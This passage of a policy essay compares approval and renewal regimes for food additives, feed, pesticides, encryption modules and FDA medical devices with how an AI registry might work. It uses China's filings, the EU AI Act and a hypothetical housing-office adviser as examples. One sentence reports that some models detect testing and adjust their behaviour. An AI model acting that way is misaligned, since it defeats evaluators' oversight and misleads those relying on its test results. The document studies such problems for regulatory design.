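China has the largest official list that serves as a condition for offering AI to the public. Its rules apply to generative AI services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Providers of these services must complete the filing procedure through local internet authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace the same test to 2022 rules that require providers of influential recommendation algorithms to file them and carry out a security assessment.

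A generative AI provider also submits a security assessment, which focuses on training data and the model's outputs. Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, providers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The document covers risks ranging from forbidden political content to discrimination.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes new filings about every two months. Its November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, and 955 applications that call a filed model directly and need only register with a local office. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

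The lighter procedure for applications resembles carry-over, since a filed model keeps its status when it is built into an application. The procedure makes sense for checking the text a model produces, although a new system prompt can change even that. It would be a poor way to approve agents, because their risks depend largely on the tools the application adds.

An application already in service must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product details page. Users can trace the number to an official record, which they cannot do for most AI products elsewhere. But having a number means only that the service has completed the procedure for public release, not that the model can judge a rent-subsidy claim accurately. The rules do not cover systems that an organisation uses only internally.

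The notice reports one changed filing and no removals. 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives totals of 1,112 filings and 731 registrations for the end of August, and the 133 filings and 224 registrations of the next two months account for the whole increase. These are cumulative counts, though, and might not fall even if a service closed or lost its status, so a buyer cannot tell from them which approvals have ended. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), another law firm's newsletter, mentions a campaign in which Chinese regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, but that figure does not show whether any of them had a filing to lose.

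### The two lists under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems and a separate list of powerful models. Neither is a positive list.

Providers must register most of the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act in the database before putting them on the market. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Systems for policing and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. An entry states its system's intended purpose and whether the system is on the market, no longer offered, or recalled. The intended purpose is the closest equivalent to the "permitted foods" in an additive's entry. But the provider writes it, and no authority approves the entry, which is separate from the conformity assessment.

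A provider that concludes its system falls within an Annex III area but is not high-risk must still register it, which gives outsiders a chance to challenge that conclusion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but the Parliament and Council kept it in the 2026 amendments to the Act. The amendments also postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so the database is unlikely to be complete before then.

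The other list names general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission, which can also designate a model on its own initiative. Providers of these models have extra duties, including testing them, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Companies may sell a general-purpose model whether or not it is on the list, and the 2026 amendments did not change that. The Commission lists a model when its capabilities call for more caution, so a listing is closer to a warning than to a mark of quality.

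## The evidence required before approval

Before the European Commission adds an entry to the Union list, the additive has to pass three tests, which are in Article 6 of the European Union's 2008 regulation:

1. On the available scientific evidence, it raises no safety concern for consumers at the proposed level of use.
2. It meets a reasonable technological need that manufacturers have no other practicable way of meeting, taking cost into account.
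3. Its use does not mislead the consumer.

The safety test assesses a substance at a particular amount, so the same substance could pass at 20 milligrams per kilogram of food and fail at 200. The rule against misleading people covers more than false labels. The regulation's preamble mentions a food's freshness, the quality of its ingredients, its nutritional value and how natural it is, so a harmless dye that made week-old fish look fresh could fail under this rule.

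An additive must also benefit consumers. This requirement is easy to meet, because help with manufacture, packing or transport counts as a benefit under the regulation, as long as the additive does not disguise faulty raw materials or unhygienic methods.

An AI registry could adopt the food-additive rules on deception almost unchanged. The city housing office would mislead tenants if its system signed letters with the name of a caseworker who had never read them. A summariser that turns an incomplete file into a fluent, confident-sounding page hides the gaps in the file, much as an additive can disguise faulty raw materials.

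### Whether an AI system should have to be needed

Most proposals for regulating AI have no equivalent to the test of need. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve adequate accuracy, but not to show that a simpler method would fail.

There is a good case for asking whether a component is needed. No assessment finds every fault, so each approved component carries some unmeasured risk, and there is little reason to accept that risk if something simpler would work. If the housing office wants a model to spot missing payslips, for example, an online form that cannot be submitted without one would be cheaper and more reliable. An authority can also use the test to remove old entries, as the Commission did when it dropped Brown FK without proving that the dye was harmful.

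On the other hand, officials cannot easily judge what people will need, because users often discover what a general-purpose model is good for only after they have it. The "other practicable means" may also be a competitor's product, in which case the test protects whoever reached the market first. If an approved model already summarises letters adequately, a strict assessor could reject a better one.

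Food law avoids most of these problems by applying the need test leniently. A colour can qualify because it makes food more visually appealing, which is true of almost any commercially successful colour. A test this lenient would exclude few AI systems.

A government that keeps a list for a whole market should probably let buyers decide whether they need a component. An organisation that keeps its own registry can more usefully ask whether a component needs the permissions it would have. The housing office may not be able to prove that it needs a language model, but it should be able to explain why the model needs the power to suspend payments on its own.

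### From a mouse study to a soft drink

For many additives, the safety test depends on an acceptable daily intake (ADI). EFSA's 2010 assessment of Brown HT (E 155), a dye used in soft drinks, cakes and confectionery, shows how toxicologists calculate one:

1. They look for the highest dose that causes no adverse effect in animals. In a long-term study of mice, this was 143 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, according to *Re-evaluation of Brown HT (E 155) as a food additive* (2010).
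2. They divide that dose by a safety factor, normally 100. This gives 1.43, which EFSA's panel rounded to an ADI of 1.5 milligrams per kilogram, as FoodIngredientsFirst's *EFSA Halves Previous ADI's for Brown HT Food Colour* reports.
3. They multiply the ADI by a person's weight. A child of 15 kilograms may take in 15 × 1.5, or 22.5 milligrams a day.
4. They compare the result with what people eat and drink. EFSA calculated that the child would reach the limit with 1.125 litres of soft drink a day at the highest level that manufacturers reported using. This implies 20 milligrams of dye per litre. At the highest level the law permitted, 450 millilitres would be enough.

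Choosing the starting dose takes judgement. Rats showed no adverse effects at 425 milligrams, the highest dose in their long-term study, and a three-generation rat study gave a no-effect dose of 250. The panel used the lower no-effect dose of 143 milligrams from the mouse study. Mice did show effects at 715 milligrams, the highest dose in that study, so the true threshold for mice lies between 143 and 715.

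The new ADI was half the previous European one, although the panel had no new studies. It had reread old ones, which journals had since published. The United Nations agencies' joint expert committee had already settled on 1.5 by 1984, while the European committee at the time allowed 3.

The factor of 100 allows for several uncertainties. Dourson and Stara (1983) list earlier toxicologists' reasons for it: people may be more sensitive than animals, some people are more sensitive than others, studies use few animals, intake is hard to estimate, and chemicals in the diet may reinforce each other. Toxicologists often treat it as two factors of ten, one for the difference between animals and people and the other for differences among people. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) disputes the common belief that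 the factor represents a worst case. The factor is a convention that does not guarantee safety, and exceeding the ADI does not necessarily cause harm.

### Which of these assumptions hold for AI

The calculation assumes that the substance stays the same, that its effect depends on the dose, that different bodies respond in broadly similar ways, and that a safety factor can cover what remains unknown.

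An AI system stays the same only while its whole deployment configuration does.

The closest equivalent to a dose is how often people use the system. Suppose the housing office's adviser wrongly recommends ending a subsidy in one file out of 1,000. Over 20,000 files a year, it would make 20 such mistakes, and capping its use at 5,000 files would reduce that to five. A registry could therefore limit how much a system is used, much as food law limits the amount of a dye in food.

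However, an acceptable daily intake (ADI) also assumes a threshold below which the substance does no appreciable harm. A wrongful eviction harms a family just as much when such mistakes are rare. Some failures also hardly depend on how much a component is used, since an agent with access to all tenants' files can leak them in one email.

The assumption of similar responses is even weaker. Mice and people share much of their biology, which gives toxicologists some reason to extrapolate from one to the other. Results on test files carry over to real files only as far as the two resemble each other. Attackers also search for inputs that make a system fail, and toxicologists face no comparable problem.

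The office can use statistics to set part of a safety margin. Suppose the adviser makes no serious mistake on 1,000 test files drawn at random from the office's caseload. If its true rate of serious mistakes were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the office can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. A rate just under that limit would still mean about 60 serious mistakes in 20,000 files. To lower that number to six, the office would need about 10,000 test files without a serious mistake.

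This margin accounts for only one of the reasons for the factor of 100, the small number of animals in a study. It does not allow for new benefit rules, a different group of tenants or a letter written to deceive the model. The office could divide its acceptable error rate by another ten to cover these, but it would have no reason to choose ten in particular. It could not do the same for a permission such as sending email, because a permission is not a quantity that can be divided.

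### What a test score can support

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that an accurate prediction does not by itself justify the decision that follows from it. One of their examples is a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay. An employer might take a low score to mean that an applicant lacks diligence and reject them. The system may predict departures well, but it has not measured diligence, and people also leave because of bad managers or better offers.

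They distinguish three kinds of validity, which also apply to the housing office. Suppose its adviser agrees with caseworkers' past decisions 95% of the time.

Construct validity means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Past decisions show what caseworkers did, which may differ from what the households were entitled to.

Evidence has internal validity if it supports the conclusion in the setting where testers collected it. If one district attached a cover sheet to files it expected to refuse, the model could learn to rely on the sheet. Splitting those files at random into training and test sets would not expose this, because the sheet would appear in both.

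A result has external validity if it also holds for other people, times and ways of working. A component's results on last year's files may be a poor guide to how it will perform for a new group of tenants.

Some AI systems meet these standards for a narrow task. Mukundan and colleagues cite software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and researchers compared the software's results with specialists' readings. This is good evidence that the software can detect the disease, but a clinic would need more evidence before letting it decide whom to refer or treat.

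One proposal is for institutions to prepare a "Validity Case", which states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it and the uses that the evidence permits. If the evidence falls short, the institution would have to narrow the use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected. This would suit a registry whose entries already have conditions of use. Assessors would also need to know the field, since no general test can reveal, for example, that a cover sheet predicts refusals.

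Developers may also train their models to do well on a published test, a separate problem that keeping the questions secret addresses. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI providers and 51 groups of customers. They compared the providers' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, with how well each model met customers' needs. Private tests narrowed the gap between the two on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

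The benchmarks in the simulation gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did, and keeping the benchmarks secret would not fix that mismatch. However, the result depends on how the researchers built the simulated market, and they present it as a source of hypotheses.

Evidence from hospitals supports the same conclusion. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review that found AI programs with strong clinical data before sale "frequently" do worse in varied real-world settings.

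Test results can also understate a system's abilities. A tester who tries a few prompts learns only how the model responds to those prompts. After release, thousands of users may find better ones, connect the model to new tools or let it make many attempts. A model that cannot identify the people in anonymised case notes may be able to do so with a search engine. Even if an entry specifies which tools the model can use, users can still write better prompts.

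Dave and colleagues note that leading developers tie release decisions to thresholds for what a model can do. A developer can leave room for later improvements by setting its warning level below the level it considers dangerous. This is the closest current AI practice to a safety factor, but the gap has no agreed default size.

Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that some recent models also detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore not behave well in use.

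### How the FDA authorises AI-enabled devices

Medicine offers the closest working example of approval before sale for AI. In the United States, most AI software that helps diagnose or treat patients needs authorisation from the FDA. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, mostly programs that help doctors read scans. Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI.

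The list is only a record, and each device gets its legal permission from a separate authorisation. The FDA compiles the list by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries of its decisions and warns that it is "not a comprehensive resource", according to IntuitionLabs, a software company.

Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This often requires no new clinical trial. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route. Another 40 used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

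EFSA also reasoned by similarity when it extended an existing ADI to a new stevia sweetener, but it examined the new production process first. Under the FDA's version, even a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as the comparison for a new one, as Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

Researchers examined the public documents for all 903 AI-enabled devices on the list at the end of August 2024. The documents reported a study of clinical performance for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and were unclear for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing data, 41 were non-randomised studies that tracked patients forward in time, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents did not give the design of the remaining 259. Fewer than a third of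 the 505 studies reported results separately for men and women.

Some of these gaps may exist because manufacturers left evidence out of their public summaries. But a search outside the FDA's files found little more. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials and publications on every device authorised by early December 2025. He could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials. Three devices had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

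Not every device needs a trial of that kind. Software that measures tumour volume can reasonably be tested against careful manual measurements. The case for a trial is stronger when the software changes which patients a doctor sees first, because accurate software may still lead doctors to worse decisions.

### What the recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's list with its recall database in November 2024. A recall can mean removing a device or correcting it, for example with a software fix. The study counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a single device could account for many events.

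Of 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these, and delays or loss of function caused 44. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The researchers estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more widely used devices, whose faults are found sooner.

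The study relied on public validation reports, excluded software updates not labelled as recalls, and followed devices cleared after 2022 for only a short time. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), weakens the link with clinical evidence. It followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one.

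But much of that difference may come from the kind of device. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone programs. After adjusting for such characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference.

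Problems with how people used the devices stood out more. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of such problems. The numbers are small and the adjusted estimate is uncertain, but approval before sale could plausibly miss these problems. For example, testing a program on stored scans can show that it misses tumours, but not that a tired radiologist has stopped checking the scans it marks as clear.

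Recall figures are an imperfect measure of how well the FDA's review works. They leave out devices that the agency rejected and devices that manufacturers abandoned because they expected rejection, so they cannot measure how much harm the review prevented. A device that has never been recalled may also be inaccurate, because its mistakes can go unnoticed for years if nobody compares its results with what happened to the patients.

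### Testing in conditions closer to use

The FDA is considering how to test generative AI, whose answers vary more than those of a program that measures tumours. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the discussion paper would match the evidence required to how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. Manufacturers would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, because benchmarks may miss problems with users, working routines or the patient population.

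One option is shadow deployment, in which a system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. The housing office could run its adviser this way for three months and compare the adviser's recommendations with caseworkers' decisions. This would test the adviser on current tenants and on letters that arrive as blurred photographs. It would not show whether caseworkers stop reading files carefully once they can see the advice, so the office would also need a trial in which caseworkers use it.

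The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the FDA has been reluctant to do this, although its guidance allows it for some devices. Lee and colleagues suggest another version, in which a clearance lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data.

An AI registry could combine this idea with a limit on use. After 1,000 test files without a serious mistake, the housing office might approve its adviser for 500 live files, with a second caseworker checking every recommendation to end a subsidy. Even at the highest error rate consistent with the test, the office would expect one or two serious mistakes in the trial, compared with 60 in a full year of use.

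## Checking again what is already approved

An approval reflects what the assessors knew at the time. Many additives on the Union list were approved decades ago, under the older directives. The 2008 regulation kept those approvals in force but required the Commission to set up a programme for EFSA to reassess the substances.

### The re-evaluation programme

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 257/2010* (European Commission, 2010) sets the rules for the re-evaluation programme. The programme covers every additive that the EU approved before 20 January 2009, except 17 that EFSA had already re-evaluated, such as the yellow dye tartrazine (E 102).

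The Commission ranked the additives by how long ago European scientists had last assessed them, whether new evidence had appeared, how widely manufacturers used them and how much people consumed. Colours came first because their assessments were the oldest, and sweeteners last because theirs were the most recent. EFSA was to finish the colours by the end of 2015, most other additives by the end of 2018 and the sweeteners by the end of 2020. Some additives had earlier deadlines, including Brown FK, amaranth and three other colours, which were due by 15 April 2010, the day the regulation took effect. That deadline was realistic only because EFSA had already started on the colours.

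EFSA re-evaluates additives on a timetable, but it may re-evaluate one ahead of schedule if new evidence points to a possible health risk or could otherwise change the safety assessment.

EFSA begins a re-evaluation with a public call for data, asking companies and anyone else with relevant information for safety studies, details of the current manufacturing process, particle sizes and the amounts manufacturers put in food. It also reviews the original opinion and, if available, the original application file, and searches the literature published since. *Update on the FAF WG Re-evaluation&Follow-up* (Rincon, 2026) sets out the later steps. A working group drafts an opinion, asking for more information where it needs to, and EFSA's expert panel finalises it. If the final opinion leaves uncertainties, the Commission can ask for a follow-up, which starts with another call for data.

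Companies that want an additive to stay on the list have to supply the data. EFSA normally ignores anything that arrives after its deadline, and if the data never arrive, the Commission may remove the additive but does not have to. It is also hard to know whom to press for data on a common additive such as citric acid, because many companies sell it and each would rather let another pay for a new study. The regulation allows them to submit data jointly but does not divide the cost among them.

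### The backlog

EFSA has missed the 2018 and 2020 deadlines by years. In June 2026, Castle told the agency's management board that EFSA had fully re-evaluated 66% of the additives, had follow-up work under way on 12% and had yet to re-evaluate 22% (*Food Additives and Flavourings Panel State of Play*, 2026).

These figures contain two discrepancies, though neither affects the overall result much. The chart is dated 31 May 2025, so either the numbers were a year old or the year is a misprint. The underlying counts of 212, 38 and 71 E numbers add up to 321, but the chart gives a total of 317. The percentages match a total of 321.

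EFSA's workplan from the following month, *Food Additives and Flavourings (FAF) Panel Workplan 2026-2027* (Smeraldi, 2026), lists seven outstanding re-evaluation opinions on sweeteners and 20 on other additives, as well as 11 follow-ups. These figures count opinions, and one opinion can cover a whole family of E numbers.

Many of the additives still to be checked look harmless. What Smeraldi calls the "true" backlog, originally due by the end of 2018, includes citric acid, acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) and the carbonates in baking powder, which are sensible choices if something has to wait. But the unfinished work also includes cyclamates (E 952), sweeteners that the United States has kept out of food since 1970, after a study linked them to bladder tumours in rats.

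Castle and Smeraldi give similar reasons for the delay. A company that applies for a new approval sends EFSA an organised file. Old additives have no such file, so EFSA has to collect and sort a large literature before it can begin, and often finds midway that it needs more. The same panel handles new applications, which have legal deadlines. Smeraldi's calendar lists a date for each new application, but work on 16 partly prepared opinions can resume only when other assessments free up staff or when missing data arrive.

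Companies' incentives make this worse. An applicant with a new product will complain if EFSA is late, because it loses sales every month. But a company whose additive is already on sale loses nothing by the delay, and could lose the product when EFSA finishes.

Castle counts 19 re-evaluation opinions in the last five years, which led to nine requests for follow-up. At that rate the 27 outstanding opinions would take about seven more years. EFSA plans a simpler approach for substances that are normal components of the body or the diet, which should help with the acids and carbonates.

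### Renewal puts the burden on the holder

A food additive's approval has no end date, so the additive stays on the list unless someone acts. Under a renewal procedure, approval lapses unless someone applies in time. The company that wants to keep selling the product then has to assemble the file, pay for any new studies and meet the deadline.

EU approvals of feed additives last ten years. When the present feed law replaced an older one in 2003, companies had to apply to keep products that the old law had approved, and for many products no one applied. In March 2013 the Commission adopted a regulation withdrawing more than 1,200 approvals for feed flavourings for this reason, according to The Poultry Site's *Commission Further Streamlines List of Authorised Additives in Animal Feed* (2013). Another act, reproduced on the Norwegian website Europalov, withdrew additives whose makers had missed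 the deadline or dropped their applications.

The Commission did not have to show that any of these products was harmful, and companies could apply again later. EFSA also avoided 1,200 assessments of flavourings that no company had thought worth an application. But a useful substance can disappear in the same way if every company expects another to apply.

Smoke flavourings show how much a renewal review can uncover. Manufacturers make them by condensing wood smoke and add them to foods such as crisps, sauces and ham. Their approvals also lasted ten years. In 2023 EFSA assessed eight of them for renewal, and for each one it either found a concern about damage to genetic material or could not rule one out. All eight opinions were negative, as Castle told the board, and no smoke flavouring remains on the EU list. Their approvals were due to expire anyway, whereas the Commission would have had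 to act to end a food additive's approval, which has no expiry date.

Even so, an end date does not force a slow authority to decide. The European Commission's *Renewal of the authorisation of propionic acid, sodium propionate and ammonium propionate* (2025) replaced approvals that began in 2013 and 2014, but only in October 2025. Under feed law, an approval stays in force past its end date if the delay is not the applicant's fault. The backlog is much larger for pesticides. EFSA's executive director put the number of unfinished pesticide renewals at about 200 in *Omnibus X* (Kriz, 2026), a May 2026 letter to a French member of parliament. The old approvals generally stay in force meanwhile because the Commission and the member states keep extending them.

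The table compares these regimes with two that cover software, which come later in the section.

| Regime | Length of approval | If the company does nothing | If the authority is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food additives | No end date | Approval continues, unless the Commission removes it for missing data | Approval continues |
| Feed additives | 10 years | Approval lapses | Approval continues until the decision |
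| Pesticides | Usually 10 years, then up to 15 | Approval lapses | Authorities extend the approval |
| Encryption modules (US) | Normally 5 years | Module moves to a "historical" list | Module moves to the historical list anyway |
| AI Act certificates | At most 4 or 5 years | Certificate lapses | No automatic extension |

### The case for dropping renewals

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to end most of these renewals, in a package of changes to food and feed law known as Omnibus X. The package would not change the re-evaluation of food additives. For feed additives, it would keep the ten-year limit only for coccidiostats and histomonostats, which control parasites in poultry and other animals, because the Commission considers them riskier. Approvals of all other feed additives would become permanent, and EFSA would reassess an additive only if there was reason to doubt its safety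 or effectiveness.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) provides the main evidence for the change. It examined about 120 feed additives that had been through renewal and found that the process had identified only one safety problem, which led to a restriction on use. A renewal costs the applicant about €294,000 on average, a figure based partly on an industry association's survey, and costs public authorities about €73,000. At those rates, the 120 renewals that led to this one restriction would have cost roughly €44 million in total.

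That is a poor return, but the comparison probably understates what renewals achieve, because officials looked only at additives whose approval the Commission had renewed. A company that expected a bad result could let its approval lapse, and its product would not be counted. All eight smoke flavourings received negative opinions, which also suggests that the value of a renewal depends heavily on the type of product.

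The Commission considered longer approval periods and rejected them. It saw no objective way to decide which additives should get more time. It also worried that, after a very long period, the original applicant might no longer exist and nobody else would notice that the approval was about to expire. Farmers could then lose access to essential vitamins or trace elements.

FEFAC (2026), which represents European feed manufacturers, strongly supports the change. According to the staff document, feed companies have asked for targeted reassessments like those for food additives. The food additive regime has no renewals, but EFSA is years behind on its reassessments.

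A stronger argument is that renewals take up time that assessors could spend on first-time assessments. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives the example of biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents. A review of the active substances already in use began in 2000 and was due to end in 2010. The EU has extended it three times, most recently to 2030, and by September 2025 it was 51% complete. Meanwhile, national authorities were already renewing some substances they had assessed early on, a few of them for the second time.

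This argument is weaker for feed additives. In Expana's *Regulatory process for feed additives in EU to be streamlined*, a Commission official says the backlog contains only additives from before the 2003 law, and that new applications and renewals face no undue delay.

Critics of the pesticide proposals also say that the EU could hire more assessors. Kriz estimated that clearing the 200 pesticide renewals would take about eight years with present resources, but three with 50 more staff and €15 million. Most of the delay is in the member states, which write the first draft of each assessment, so the gain would depend on how much they let EFSA help. In an open letter, 573 researchers and doctors cited EFSA's view that a modest increase in resources would help and asked the European Parliament to pause (Økologisk Nu, *573 researchers and experts warn*, 2026). Thin (2026) objects in *X Marks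 The Spot* that pesticides could stay on sale indefinitely without a check against new science. The Commission's proposal would let it select substances for a full renewal or a targeted reassessment, but someone would have to decide to start one.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 30 September 2026. It accepted permanent approvals for most feed additives, but only for low-risk substances among pesticides. Approvals for other pesticides, and for biocides, would generally last 15 years at first and 25 on renewal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). Friends of the Earth Europe's *Pesticide omnibus* (2026) compares this with the current 10 and 15 years for pesticides and calls the result a disaster for health and nature.

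The Parliament's draft report, by contrast, would extend permanent approval to around 200 pesticides now awaiting renewal, according to *EU opens the door to forever pesticides*, by the campaign group foodwatch. As of mid-October, members of the Parliament had set no date for a vote (Fox, 2026, *MEPs pause a vote on an EU pesticides bill*), and by 26 November they had still not adopted a position (FoodNavigator, 2026, *Omnibus X*). The Council's presidency had hoped for a deal by the end of the year, which now looks unlikely.

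Since April 2025, Great Britain has no longer required renewals for feed additives, genetically modified food and feed, or smoke flavourings, though regulators can still review an approval when new evidence appears. The Food Standards Agency argued that this would free its staff for new applications. The reform covers smoke flavourings, the group in which EU regulators found the most problems at renewal. It may not last, because in May 2025 the UK and the EU agreed to work towards a deal under which Britain would follow EU food safety rules, and Britain might then have to bring back whatever renewals the EU keeps.

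### Expiry dates for encryption software

The United States has run a registry of software with expiry dates for years. Under FIPS 140, a federal standard, agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use a validated cryptographic module (the software or hardware that does the encrypting), so for them the registry is a positive list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with Canada's cyber security agency, and accredited laboratories do the testing. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

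A validation normally lasts five years, during which the module is on the active list and agencies can buy it for new systems. When the validation expires, the module moves to the historical list. Agencies should not buy it for new systems after that, but they may keep using it in an existing one if they judge the risk acceptable. NIST also has a revoked list, for modules that agencies can no longer count as validated. The historical list is useful because an agency may need months or years to replace the encryption in a large records system, and would otherwise have to break the rules or switch the system off.

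NIST can also retire all certificates issued under an old version of a standard at once. FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2, and NIST set September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to the historical list, even those less than five years old. Vendors needed new validations by then, but many modules waited more than a year for NIST's review after laboratory testing was finished. To shorten the queue, NIST introduced interim validations in 2024, which involve a lighter review and last two years.

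Security patches cause a different difficulty. A certificate covers particular versions of a module, so when a vendor repairs a flaw, the new version is not validated. An agency then has to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a safer one that officially gives no protection. NIST has a faster procedure for such repairs, but attackers can use a published flaw within days. In January 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, issued a policy that lets providers install security updates before the updated modules are validated.

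### Certificates under the EU's AI Act

Some approvals under the AI Act also expire. When an independent assessor (a "notified body") certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. If the provider asks, the assessor can extend it by up to the same length, but only after reassessing the system. The assessor can also suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem.

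These dates don't affect most providers of Annex III systems, including the provider of the housing office's adviser, because they assess their own systems and so have no certificate that could expire. They have to monitor their systems in use, but they don't have to reassess them by any set date.

### Dates and triggers for an AI registry

An AI registry could copy the food programme and keep each approval in force until an event triggered a review. Sensible triggers would include a new model version, a serious incident, a newly discovered method of attack or a change in the law that the system applies. But someone has to notice the event and report it. If the city changed its benefit rules and the housing office's adviser began to make more mistakes, tenants would see only that the office had refused them. The registry would probably also develop a backlog like EFSA's, because impatient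 departments would always be waiting for its staff to assess new components.

A fixed expiry date catches problems that nobody reports. It also removes components that nobody wants any more. This matters more for software than for food, because a forgotten tool that can still open tenants' files gives an attacker a way in, whereas Brown FK could do no harm while no manufacturer used it. If no department asks to keep such a tool, the registry should switch off its access.

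The Commission's objection to the cost of renewals is weaker for AI. Feed companies spend much of the money on safety studies and staff time. The housing office could rerun its stored test files on the adviser in an afternoon, add a few hundred recent cases and list any complaints since the last review. The recent cases are essential because the old files could not show a mistake about a new benefit rule. Most renewals could then be short, with a full assessment only where the results had worsened or the use had changed.

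Different periods for different components should also be easier to justify. The Commission found no objective way to rank feed additives, but a registry can rank components by what they can do. A summariser that only reads files could have a longer period than an agent that can suspend payments.

The registry must decide in advance what happens when its staff don't finish a review before an approval expires. If the approval continues, the expiry date will have little effect, as is often the case for pesticides. If it lapses, a department loses a working system through no fault of its own. For low-risk uses, a version of the historical list would be a reasonable compromise. The department could keep using its existing system but not extend it to new tasks or users. An agent that suspends payments should lose that power on the expiry date, and caseworkers would go back to making those decisions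 until the review was finished.

Security fixes need an exception. A department should be able to install one at once and rerun the tests straight afterwards. If the tests fail, it should be able to go back to the previous version or switch the system off. The expiry date should stay the same, since otherwise a supplier that issued a fix every month would never face a full review.

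## The decision to withdraw an approval

A review can show that an approval rests on weak evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether to end it. European authorities ended the approvals of Brown FK, Red 2G, titanium dioxide and avoparcin without identifying anyone these substances had made ill. They acted on doubts, some much stronger than others. In 2026 the US government twice acted on doubts about AI models, under rules that were far less specific about how much doubt was enough.

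### Brown FK and missing data

The evidence on Brown FK had a gap dating from the 1980s. According to Aguilar and colleagues, the European scientific committee of the time set an acceptable daily intake (ADI) of 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The United Nations agencies' joint expert committee set a temporary ADI of half that, then withdrew it in 1987 because it considered the toxicity data inadequate. In one cancer study, rats on the highest dose had shown changes, but the researchers had not used a microscope to examine tissue from the rats on lower doses. Nobody could therefore tell at what dose the changes began, and that dose is the starting point for setting an ADI.

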